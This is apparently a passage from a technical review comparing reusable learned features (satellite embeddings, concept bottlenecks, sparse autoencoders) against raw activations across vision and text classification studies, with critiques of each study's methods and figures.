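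Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks learned different subsets of the useful features. That is plausible, but two other things changed. One ResNet50 supplies 2,048 features and four supply 8,192, so the probe has more inputs. Each joined network also trained for fewer steps, which may have left it less specialised to ImageNet. Testing a single network stopped at 80,000 steps would have shown how much of the gain comes from stopping early. Training takes no more compute than before, but every new picture has to pass through four or five networks, and there are four or five times as many features for anyone who wants to name them.

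### One encoder for several vision tasks

Another reason to share features is to save computation. In *Shared Neural Space*, Li, Bartosz and colleagues at Samsung (2025) trained an encoder to turn a picture into two grids of numbers from which a decoder can rebuild it. They also trained it so that rotating, scaling or shifting a picture has the same effect on the grids. Separate networks for removing noise, estimating depth and outlining objects then start from these grids instead of from pixels.

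The shared features carried over slightly better to new data. A network trained to label street scenes on one dataset and tested on another reached an average overlap with the correct regions of 0.601 using the shared features, compared with 0.589 using pixels. The error in depth estimates fell from 15.0% to 14.2%. Noise removal took 0.82 seconds instead of 1.46, including encoding and decoding, but the team compared only the two noise removers' speed and size, not the quality of their pictures.

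Sharing features saved almost no computation in outlining objects. At a resolution of 1280×720, the network needed 121.39 billion operations with the shared features and 121.85 billion without them, a saving of 0.46 billion per task. The encoder that produces the shared features needs 95.55 billion operations, so a system would have to run 208 such tasks on the same picture to save any computation overall. Sharing saves much computation only when the shared part replaces most of each task's work, as it does with a linear probe on frozen features but not in this design.

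### Cars in street images

Field studies test features on social outcomes that weren't chosen to suit the network. The car survey by Gebru and colleagues is a good case because its features are readable and its errors are well documented. Their model uses 88 summaries for each area rather than the 2,657 car categories themselves. The summaries include the average price and fuel economy of the cars, the share that are hybrids, and the share from each of 58 makes. They fitted the weights on areas in counties whose names begin with A, B or C, and tested them on areas in the other counties.

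Predictions from the same 88 numbers were better for some outcomes than for others. Across the test cities, the correlation between predictions and census figures was 0.87 for the share of Asian residents and 0.82 for income. For education, it ranged from 0.70 for graduate degrees to 0.54 for people who had not finished high school. For the 2008 presidential vote, the correlation with actual results was 0.73 across cities and 0.57 across precincts, which have about 1,000 people each. Squaring the two vote correlations gives the share of the variation explained, 53% for cities and 32% for precincts.

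Some of the precinct results are less impressive than they look. In Gilbert, Arizona, the model classified 58 of 60 precincts correctly. Only two of the 60 were Democratic, so calling every precinct Republican would also have been right for 58.

The car classifier named the exact category only 33% of the time, but it got the make right in 66% of cases and could tell American from foreign cars in 88%. The income estimates could still be good because the model averages over many cars, and many mistakes leave the relevant property unchanged. For example, a 2007 Honda Accord mistaken for a 2008 one is still classified as a fairly new Honda. But averaging doesn't remove errors that lean in one direction. When the classifier got the make wrong, it tended to choose a more popular one, so an area with many rare cars would look more ordinary than it is.

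### Objects in satellite images

Street images and cars are rare in many poor countries. In *Generating Interpretable Poverty Maps using Object Detection in Satellite Images*, Ayush, Uzkent and colleagues (2020) used satellite images of Uganda with a resolution of 30 centimetres. They used an object detector trained on xView, a worldwide collection with about a million labelled objects, to count ten kinds of object, including trucks, passenger vehicles, buildings and boats. The outcome to be predicted was average daily consumption per person in 320 villages and neighbourhoods, taken from a household survey. Because the survey had shifted the locations by up to 5 kilometres to protect privacy, the team searched a 10-by-10-kilometre square around each one and found 768,404 objects in all.

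A model made of many small decision trees explained 54% of the variation using only the ten counts. A method based on unnamed features from a network trained to predict night-time brightness from daytime pictures had explained 41%. A network trained directly on the daytime pictures explained 4%, but that comparison isn't fair because it received only the central one of the 1,156 image tiles for each location.

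The 54% is probably somewhat optimistic too, because it was the best of 32 combinations of features and models, all tested on the same 320 places. The lead over 41% doesn't depend on picking the best result, since all eight combinations that used decision trees reached at least 45%. But a plain linear formula on the same ten counts, without the trees, explained only 31%, which would have made these features look worse than the unnamed ones.

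Setting the truck count to zero reduced accuracy more than removing any other object, and places with more trucks tended to have higher predicted consumption. Ayush and colleagues connect this with better roads and transport links. An official can understand such a model and challenge its predictions, but may trust the object names too much. On ten Ugandan pictures that the team labelled by hand, the detector found about 45% of the trucks and 50% of the buildings. It hardly worked at all for helipads, construction sites and vehicle lots, even on xView's own test pictures, so a zero weight on "construction site" would not show whether construction matters.

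### General-purpose satellite features

MOSAIKS, a system for reusing satellite images, does without names and without a trained network. Rolf, Proctor and colleagues (2020), in *A Generalizable and Accessible Approach to Machine Learning with Global Satellite Imagery*, cut small patches at random from satellite pictures and compared each patch with every position in every image. In simplified form, feature k of an image is

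x_k = average over all positions p of σ(patch_k · window_p),

where window_p is the part of the image at position p and σ is a non-linear function. If a patch happens to show the edge of a roof, its feature will tend to be high in images with many similar edges. Nobody checks what the patches show.

MOSAIKS computed 8,192 features for each of 100,000 images of the United States, each covering about a square kilometre, before the seven outcomes to predict were chosen. For each outcome, a user only has to fit a linear formula with a penalty on large weights. The features explained 91% of the variation in forest cover, 85% in night-time lights, 72% in population density, 68% in elevation, 53% in road length, 52% in house prices and 45% in income. A deep network trained separately for each outcome explained 4 percentage points more on average. Training those networks took 7.9 hours per outcome,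 or about 55 hours for all seven. MOSAIKS took less than two hours to compute the features and about seven minutes per outcome after that.

Random features work well here, even though Yosinski's networks fell to near chance with three or more random layers. MOSAIKS uses only one layer, with a very large number of features. Rolf and colleagues also point out that satellites photograph everything from a fixed distance and angle, so a network has less need to learn to recognize a car from both the front and the side. Features from a network trained on ordinary photographs did much worse than MOSAIKS on all seven outcomes.

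The failures are mostly in predicting social and economic outcomes. Rolf and colleagues tested the features on 12 questions from the US census survey and explained 34% of the variation on average, from 52% for the age of buildings down to 6% for the share of income that households spend on rent. Social outcomes also require many labels. With 500 labelled images, the model reached 87% of its full accuracy for forest cover but only 28% for income and 26% for house prices. When the team trained on some squares of a large checkerboard and tested on the others, accuracy fell by about a third for house prices but hardly changed for forests.

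Google's AlphaEarth, a trained successor, is a network that summarises a year of observations of each 10-metre square of land in 64 numbers (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, *AlphaEarth Foundations*, 2025). Google has published the numbers for 2017 to 2024. The training data include optical and radar images, elevation, climate records, land-cover maps and text from Wikipedia, according to *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026). The numbers are labelled A00 to A63 and have no assigned meanings.

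Brown and colleagues tested AlphaEarth's features on 15 mapping tasks, such as identifying crops, tree types and changes in land use, using simple classifiers. The competitors included MOSAIKS. With up to 300 labelled examples per class, AlphaEarth's errors were on average 24% smaller than those of the best competitor for each task. With ten examples per class they were 10% smaller, and with one example 4% smaller. The advantage was smallest when labels were scarcest, although scarce labels are the main reason for building such a library. Several tests concern land cover, which was also in the training data, and this may have helped AlphaEarth.

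Researchers have since tried AlphaEarth on many other problems. *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (2026) reviews several of these trials, including one in which adding the features to existing models reduced errors by 14% to 23%. Social outcomes are again harder to predict. *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space* (2026) tested 14 of them in six US metropolitan areas. AlphaEarth explained 69% of the variation in obesity, 48% in violent crime, 44% in income and 16% in cycling, and did better overall than two other pretrained satellite models. *AEF-Econ* (2026) also found that AlphaEarth's performance on socioeconomic tasks was limited, and concluded that a model trained on the whole world needs adapting before use outside its own field.

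Unnamed features can also carry information that a user doesn't expect. In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (2026), simple models predicted the location of a farm from its AlphaEarth features with an average error of 168 to 193 kilometres, compared with 1,350 for random guesses. A model of income could therefore learn which regions are rich instead of what wealth looks like from above. It would do well on new places in the same regions and badly elsewhere, and a user couldn't tell why from the weights on A00 to A63.

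### Readable and unreadable sets compared

The table puts the economic results side by side. The figure for cars is the square of the reported correlation.

| Source | Features | Readable? | Outcome | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru and colleagues | 88 summaries of cars | yes | income, US cities | 67% |
| Ayush and colleagues | counts of 10 kinds of object | yes | consumption, Ugandan villages and neighbourhoods | 54% |
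| Rolf and colleagues | 8,192 random features | no | income, square kilometres in the US | 45% |
| *Earth Embeddings Reveal Diverse Urban Signals from Space* | 64 AlphaEarth features | no | income, neighbourhoods in six US areas | 44% |

The readable sets have the higher numbers, but the rows measure different things. Whole cities are easier to predict than small areas because local oddities average out, as the car study's voting results show. Only the Ugandan study compares readable and unreadable features on the same outcome, and the readable ones scored 13 percentage points higher with 320 labelled places. A model that uses ten counts also has far fewer weights to fit than one that uses 8,192 features, which helps when labels are scarce.

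The unreadable feature sets are useful for more tasks. MOSAIKS can estimate forest cover and elevation, which are hard to infer from a list of cars. It also required no labelled objects, while the Ugandan counts relied on the million labels in xView. A government that wants rough maps of many things, and has thousands of ground measurements to fit and test them, would probably do better with MOSAIKS or AlphaEarth. Object counts have an advantage if the government has to explain to a village why it received no aid, because the village can check a count of trucks.

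## Readable features compared with raw activations

The Ugandan study compared object counts with features from a different network trained on different data, so it can't isolate how much performance is lost by using named features. A cleaner test trains two linear classifiers on the same frozen network, one on its raw activations and the other on named features computed from those activations. The named features can't contain more information than the activations, but they may make the useful information easier to find, which should matter most when labels are scarce.

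### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model predicts a label in two steps. It first computes a score for each concept on a list, such as "yellow belly" or "black crown" for birds, and then predicts the species from those scores alone. In the most common version both steps are linear:

c = W_c z,  y = W_F c + b.

Here z contains the activations of a pretrained network, c contains the concept scores, and y contains a score for each label. With a list of 100 concepts, the label classifier takes 100 numbers as input, no matter how many activations the network has.

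*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) trained networks to produce concept scores that matched human labels. A person can correct a wrong score in such a model and see how the prediction changes. The paper also reports results for an approach that takes less compute, fitting linear probes for the concepts to a network trained without them. The average correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.84 with the bottleneck and 0.72 with the probes.

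Labelling every training picture with every concept takes a lot of work, so later versions use concepts learned elsewhere. A post-hoc concept bank is a set of directions in the activation space of a finished network, one for each concept. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes three ways to find these directions: subtracting the average activations of pictures without the concept from the average of pictures with it, training a probe for each concept, or splitting a table of activations into a few main directions and naming them afterwards. The labelled pictures often come from Broden, the collection used in Network Dissection. The bank is a small feature library because each new task requires only a new label classifier. Some versions also give the label classifier the raw activations, which restores any lost accuracy, but the classifier can then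 predict labels without using the concepts.

Label-free bottlenecks use a language model to list concepts for each class and CLIP to score how well each concept fits a picture, so they need no labelled concepts.

The loss in accuracy varies a lot between designs. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) compares 13 bottleneck models with a linear probe on the same CLIP network. On one dataset, the probe reached 73.8% accuracy. Ten of the models scored lower, down to 57.3%, and three scored higher, up to 76.5%. The best model also trains the last stage of the network, which the probe leaves frozen, so its lead is not evidence that using concepts improves accuracy.

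### Finding the features first and naming them afterwards

A list written in advance may contain concepts that the network can't detect. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) find the features first and name them afterwards. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for CC3M, a large collection of captioned pictures. CLIP represents text and pictures in the same space, so they can name each feature after whichever of the 20,000 most frequent English words has the representation closest to it in direction. They then freeze the named features and train a sparse linear classifier on them for each of four datasets, none of which was used to choose the features.

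The table shows accuracy in percent using one version of CLIP. Places365 contains pictures of scenes, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

| Features | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw CLIP activations | 80.2 | 55.1 | 96.2 | 83.1 |
| *Discover-then-Name*, one list for all four | 79.5 | 55.1 | 96.0 | 82.1 |
| Best earlier bottleneck, with a list for each dataset | 79.3 | 52.6 | 95.7 | 81.2 |

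The shared list lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point compared with raw activations, and it did better than lists made for each dataset. With a CLIP model based on ResNet-50, however, the largest drop was 2.8 points, on CIFAR-100, where some of the earlier bottlenecks did slightly better than the shared list.

The names are less dependable than the accuracy. In a user study, people found entries closely aligned with their word mostly consistent and well named, but many of the poorly aligned entries had no clear meaning. The word list also contains only single words, so entries for arch bridges and suspension bridges were both called "bridges". When Rao and colleagues removed that word, the entries were named "Prague" and "Lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges. One explanation for the label "junkyard" included the concept "toaster", apparently because of a corroded surface.

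*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) points out that this way of naming works only with CLIP, which limits accuracy on some datasets. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) also starts from CLIP's activations, but uses a multimodal language model to name each concept from the images that score highest on it. It then discards concepts that a language model rates as poor.

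### Random concepts

A bottleneck can be accurate even if its concept names mean nothing. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) cites earlier work in which CLIP classified pictures about as well with random words and characters as with meaningful text. Other researchers had found that randomly chosen concepts approached the accuracy of a carefully chosen list when there were enough of them.

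Srivastava's team proved a theorem that explains the second result. Suppose that the network has d activations and that k random directions replace the concepts. A linear classifier on the k random scores can then imitate any linear classifier on the activations, with an average squared error of at most

λ (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d.

Here w holds the weights of the classifier to be imitated, and λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. An example with two activations, p and q, shows why the error disappears. Let the random "concepts" be

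c₁ = 2p + q and c₂ = p − q.

Then p = (c₁ + c₂)/3 and q = (c₁ − 2c₂)/3, so a linear classifier can recover both activations and make the same predictions it would have made from them. Calling c₁ "striped" and c₂ "furry" would not change its accuracy.

The dictionary in *Discover-then-Name* has many more entries than CLIP has activations. The theorem doesn't apply to it exactly, because its encoder is not linear and its classifiers are trained to use few entries. Still, with so many features, matching the performance of the raw activations is weak evidence that the names are right.

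Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that activations usually vary in far fewer than d independent ways, so scores along a modest number of random directions can preserve nearly all the information in them. On CIFAR-100, bottlenecks with named concepts did only marginally better than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions.

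One remedy is to limit how many concepts each decision may use. Srivastava and colleagues compared models at an average of five concepts per class, and their own method beat earlier bottlenecks by 4 to 51 percentage points. That method uses an object detector to check whether a concept is visible in each training picture. Another remedy is to arrange the decisions in a tree, with separate concepts at each branch. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), such a tree reached only 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random concepts, less than an ordinary bottleneck with the same number of concepts. A low score is good here because it means meaningless concepts can't produce high accuracy.

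### Leakage through the scores

A correctly named concept can also pass on more than its name says. Suppose that "has wheels" usually gets a score of 0.9 for cars and 0.8 for buses. The label classifier can use this difference to tell them apart, even though both have wheels. Someone reading the explanation would see a large weight on "has wheels" and learn nothing about how the model really separates the two. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as

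max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0).

Replacing the predicted scores with the true concept values can show whether the classifier uses the concepts as named. If it does, accuracy should rise. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose for three kinds of bottleneck but fell sharply for a label-free one, so a person who corrected that model's concepts would make its predictions worse.

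A method's leakage also depends on the data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) found that Srivastava's method largely avoided leakage on one dataset but had a leakage score of 92% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 41%, with "big lips" and "bald" among the leakiest concepts.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1, as some models described in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) do, removes much of the extra information. In the example, cars and buses would both get a 1. A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information predicted concepts carry about the label than their true values do. One design scored 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary bottleneck, but only because it bypassed its concepts and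 predicted the label from the picture.

### Concept banks used on unfamiliar pictures

A shared bank has to work on images unlike those used to build it. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this with artificial images of objects, such as a red striped square, for which they knew every true concept. They learned the concept directions from several sources and fitted a label classifier to the concept scores. They then replaced that classifier with the correct rule for deriving labels from concepts, which works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

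| Source of the concept labels | Concepts predicted correctly | Accuracy, fitted classifier | Accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text descriptions | 85% | 100% | 4% |

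The fitted classifier was almost perfect every time because it could learn to compensate for wrong scores. With the correct rule, the Grounding DINO version barely beat the 3% or so expected from guessing. Schmalwasser's team think the detector failed because it was trained on natural photographs, while these images showed plain shapes on white.

Random labelling errors did little harm because they are unrelated to the activations and average out in training. Consistent errors don't average out, so if a labelling program marks "boat" wherever there is water, the bank will contain a direction for water labelled "boat".

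Users can check for some of this without labelling any concepts, by training a simple classifier on the network's activations to tell the bank's original pictures from the new ones. In this experiment, the more easily the classifier could separate the two sets, the more errors the concept scores contained, with a correlation above 0.9. Users could run this test before applying a bank to X-rays or drone images.

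### SAE features in vision models

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the final outputs of three networks for ImageNet pictures. For each network, they then fitted one linear classifier to the SAE features and another to the raw output. The test pictures included four collections with ImageNet's labels but different kinds of image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

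| Test pictures | DINOv2, raw | DINOv2, SAE | CLIP, raw | CLIP, SAE | ResNet, raw | ResNet, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 | 28.8 | 25.4 |
| Especially hard photographs | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Artworks | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 | 27.3 | 23.2 |

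SAE features beat raw activations in only 7 of the 15 comparisons on unfamiliar pictures, although Olson and colleagues emphasise the gains. The largest gain was 3.6 points, and the largest loss was almost 9 points, on artworks. The SAEs were trained only on ImageNet, which may explain why they discarded information needed for paintings and cartoons. The researchers lacked the computing time to thoroughly tune the classifiers that used raw activations, and they say that tuning might have improved those classifiers.

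Some SAE features matched broad categories. In a late layer of DINOv2, 90 features each covered several ImageNet classes that together made up a whole group, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments.

### Two studies of text classifiers

For text, two studies from 2025 used the same published dictionaries, Gemma Scope, and reached opposite conclusions.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested them on detecting toxic messages, harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The team first added up each SAE entry's values over all the tokens of a text:

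F_i = f_i(token 1) + f_i(token 2) + … + f_i(token n).

They then replaced F_i with 1 if it was above 1 and with 0 otherwise. For example, an entry with the value 0.4 on each of three tokens has the sum 1.2 and becomes 1. A linear classifier took all these zeros and ones as input, between 16,000 and 131,000 depending on the dictionary.

On most tasks, classifiers using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features outperformed both a probe on the raw activations at the last token and a classifier based on word counts. The measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when a classifier finds most of the toxic texts and wrongly flags few others. For toxic messages in several languages, the SAE features scored between 0.85 and 0.90, and the last-token probe scored between 0.80 and 0.85. Classifiers trained on English and applied to other languages scored 15% to 20% lower than ones trained on the target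 language.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether one sentence followed logically from another. They used only the last token's SAE features and raw activations. For each task, they kept the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between the two answers, and fitted a linear probe to them.

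A further experiment simulated someone who wants the best classifier, by any method. This person tries five standard methods on raw activations, including linear probes and small neural networks, and keeps the one that does best on validation data. The experiment measured whether adding SAE probes to the options improved results on test data. Under standard conditions, with up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe did best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes made the average test result slightly worse.

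SAE features should have had their best chance under harder conditions, so the team tried four:

- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They changed the share of positive examples to anything from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- For eight tasks they changed the test inputs, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

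SAE probes sometimes did best on validation data for as many as 40 tasks, but adding them gave no average gain at any level of data scarcity or class imbalance. Validation data are a poor guide when labels are wrong or inputs have changed, so for those cases the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on the raw activations. The SAE probe did worse on average.

### Why the two studies disagree

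Gallifant's SAE features are summed over the whole text, but the raw activations they are compared with come only from the last token. If a long message contains one insult near the beginning, the summed features will reflect it, while the last token's activations may hardly do so.

Kantamneni and colleagues measured how much this matters on 60 of their tasks. With only the last token on both sides, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time. When the SAE probes could use each entry's highest value anywhere in the text, they won 19.6%. The team then gave the raw activations a comparable advantage, with a probe of the form

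score = Σ_t a_t (h_t · v), where a_t is proportional to exp(h_t · q).

Here h_t is the list of activations at token t. The probe learns q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which determines what the probe measures at each token. When the comparison allowed either whole-text or last-token versions for both SAE features and raw activations, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent advantage of whole-text SAE features therefore came from comparing them with a weak baseline.

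The choice of tasks probably explains some of the rest. A few words anywhere in a text can be enough to identify a toxic message or a jailbreak, which suits a method that records whether each entry was ever active. Kantamneni's tasks are much more varied. Gallifant and colleagues also suggest that keeping all the features, rather than a small selection, preserved a stronger signal for toxicity. But when they averaged over all combinations of languages, layers and models, small selections had a higher mean score than the full set, though a lower peak.

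Kantamneni's comparison is fairer for someone who wants the most accurate classifier from a model's activations, because it gives both methods the same text and tunes them with similar effort. Gallifant's comparison with word counts is more useful to someone who needs a readable classifier and would otherwise count words, since word counts are also readable and the SAE features outperformed them. However, nobody can read a formula with 131,000 weights in full, so this person would probably want a 16-feature probe like Kantamneni's. Gallifant's accuracy figures don't apply to a probe that small.

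### Choosing a feature by its name

In both studies, labelled examples determined the weights. A library user without labelled examples may instead pick the entry with the right name. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on 500 concepts taken from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope entries. A language model wrote texts containing each concept, and the researchers added texts without it, some of which used the same word in another sense.

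The measure is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Uses labelled examples? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | yes | 0.942 |
| Linear probe on activations | yes | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | no | 0.929 |
| SAE entry with the best score on labelled examples | yes | 0.917 |
| Word counts | yes | 0.914 |
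| SAE entry with the matching description | no | 0.695 |

The first method subtracts the average activations of texts without the concept from the average activations of texts with it, then multiplies new activations by the resulting direction.

Most of the SAE's deficit comes from the descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used 144 labelled texts to pick an entry, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary usually contained a good detector, but its description named something else. They acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions tend to focus on single words and miss broader ideas.

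The test also favours methods that learn from examples. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept, while Gemma wrote those without it. A trained classifier, unlike an SAE entry chosen by name, can therefore improve its score by recognising which model wrote a text. The high score for word counts suggests that the two sets of texts differed considerably in wording.

The practical case for a library is weak when someone can already name the concept. Wu's team put the cost of each generated example at less than $0.00006, so 144 of them cost less than a cent. Averaging the model's activations on them takes almost no computing power and gives a better detector than the library entry. An SAE doesn't need the concept in advance, which is useful for discovering new ones. SAEs also did poorly in AxBench at changing what a model writes, though *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform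 simple baselines there.

### Moving feature weights to another dataset

If features are reusable, knowledge of which ones matter might also carry over between tasks. Hao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PULSE* for the task of choosing which solved examples to put in a language model's prompt. These examples often improve the model's answers, but some help much more than others.

For each of 64 training questions, the team tried 32 sets of examples and compared them in pairs. An SAE feature got a large weight if differences in its activation correlated with differences in how strongly the model favoured the right answer. For a new question, the method selects examples with similar SAE features, counting heavily weighted features more.

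One of the clearer cases of SAE features beating raw activations comes from tests on four datasets: news topics, restaurant reviews, laptop reviews and emotions in conversations. With four examples per prompt, Gemma 2 2B averaged 77.34% accuracy using SAE features with weights from the same dataset, and 76.05% with weights from one of the others. With raw activations and weights from the same dataset, accuracy was 73.38%.

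The drop from 77.34% to 76.05% is small partly because the weights add little. Choosing examples by the unweighted similarity of their SAE features gave 74.65%. The full method adds 2.69 points to this with a dataset's own weights and 1.40 points with weights from another dataset. At most about half of the weights' benefit therefore carries over to another dataset, and probably less, because the full method also avoids near-duplicate examples, which may account for part of both gains.

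Transfer worked best between similar tasks. On restaurant reviews, weights from laptop reviews gave 79.69%, compared with 77.73% for the restaurant reviews' own weights. On emotions, weights from news topics gave 60.94%, compared with 68.36% for that dataset's own weights and 66.80% for the best method without weights. Hao and colleagues conclude that some features are general and others are task-specific. Since the language model itself produces the answers, the experiment doesn't show how well a probe on SAE features would transfer.

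### What readability buys

When a readable classifier is about as accurate as an unreadable one, its main advantage is that people can repair it. Rao's team trained a bottleneck on photographs in which every waterbird was over water and every land bird over land, and allowed it five concepts per class. They then kept only the concepts related to birds. On test photographs with mixed backgrounds, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4%, and for waterbirds over land it rose from 57.5% to 71.3%. Kirichenko's team had fixed a similar fault by retraining on balanced data. Deleting concepts requires no new photographs, but a person must be able to tell from the names which concepts concern birds, and raw activations have no names.

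Feature names can also help people find faults in data. One of Kantamneni's tasks was to tell human writing from text by ChatGPT, and one of the best SAE features for it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The team then checked the data and found that the AI texts ended in a full stop more often, while the human ones often ended in a space. Another feature helped them find wrongly labelled sentences in a well-known collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They later found both problems using ordinary logistic regression, by looking at the texts it scored highly. The SAE made this more convenient because Neuronpedia already had descriptions and example texts, and the probe could be split into separate features.

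Readable features can also make failures easier to explain. One entry detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on the scale used in AxBench, but scored only 0.64 after the team translated the test sentences into French. Because the entry had a clear description, they knew what to check. They translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the entry was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Logistic regression on the raw activations often performed better on changed inputs, so although the readable probe was easier to diagnose here, it also needed diagnosis more.

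All of this depends on the feature descriptions being accurate. For a task about places in Italy, the best feature scored 0.989 but was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone removing features from the classifier based on their descriptions would have deleted the most useful one.

A text classifier can be readable without named features. *Emb-GAM* uses a language model to turn each word or phrase of a text into a list of numbers, adds the lists up, and fits a linear formula to the total. The final score is a sum of contributions from the individual phrases, so a user can see how much "property tax" raised it and "thank you" lowered it. The numbers in the lists have no names, so nobody has to trust a description of them. But the user sees only phrases, and has to notice without help that "property tax", "the new levy" and "what the city takes from us" are all complaints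 about taxes.

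## Whether the extracted features are real and repeatable

A feature library is worth sharing only if another team, starting from the same network, would find mostly the same entries. Accurate classifiers and sensible names don't show this, because random concepts can also support accurate classifiers and a wrong description can still score well. Nobody has a list of a real network's true features to compare an SAE's entries with, so researchers can instead test SAEs on artificial activations made from features they chose themselves.

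### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions. Each feature is a random direction fᵢ, and each artificial list of activations is

x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀.

Here bᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and cᵢ is its strength, which varies around 1. On average, 20 features are present at once. The team trained four types of SAE on these activations: top-k, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens instead of within each token. They gave every SAE the right dictionary size and number of active entries, which nobody knows for a real network.

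They then measured the cosine of the angle between each planted direction and the closest SAE entry, which is 1 when the two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In a simple version of the test, where all features were equally common, Top-k found 99.9% of them. The other three types found almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK, one of the three, had an entry with a cosine above 0.8 for only 3 of the 3,200 features.

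In a more realistic version, the most common features were present in about 6% of the samples and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

A wrong dictionary can reconstruct activations well because it has so many combinations to choose from. In a space of 100 dimensions, a mixture of 100 linearly independent directions can produce any point exactly. An SAE that picks the best 20 of 3,200 directions will often get fairly close, even if none of them is a planted feature. Omitting rare features also adds little to the total error, so a library trained to minimize that error might have a good entry for cars and none for car fires.

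The test is probably harder than real activations in one respect, because its active features are more crowded and so interfere with each other more. It has one active feature for every 5 dimensions, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real language model typically had 160 active entries in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. But the planted features occur independently, while real ones often occur together, which the team expects to make recovery harder. The team also tried the four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, and top-k again did best. With 20 active entries, the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest entry was 0.64 for top-k and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

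### Partly random dictionaries

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that were partly unable to learn. They trained all of them on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 entries each, and held back learning in three ways:

- With a frozen decoder, the entries' directions stay at their random starting values. The encoder still learns when each entry should be active.
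- With a frozen encoder, random weights determine what each entry responds to. Training sets only its threshold and its direction in the decoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine with its random start has to stay at 0.8 or higher.

A partly random dictionary scored surprisingly close to an ordinary one. The interpretability score, which measures how well a description predicts when an entry is active, was 0.87 for the partly random dictionary and 0.90 for the ordinary one. A probe that uses only the best entry for a concept had an accuracy of 0.69 with the partly random dictionary and 0.72 with the ordinary one. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language that Parisians speak, the partly random dictionary scored 0.73 and the ordinary one scored 0.72.

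These pairs use the best partly random dictionary for each test, and no single dictionary did well on every test. The table gives the results for BatchTopK.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probe, one entry | Probe, five entries | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
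| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Guessing gives a probe accuracy of 0.50, so the ordinary dictionary has a considerable lead when the probe uses five entries. Across all the models and SAE types in the repeated experiments, the ordinary dictionary was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-entry probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with only three runs of each.

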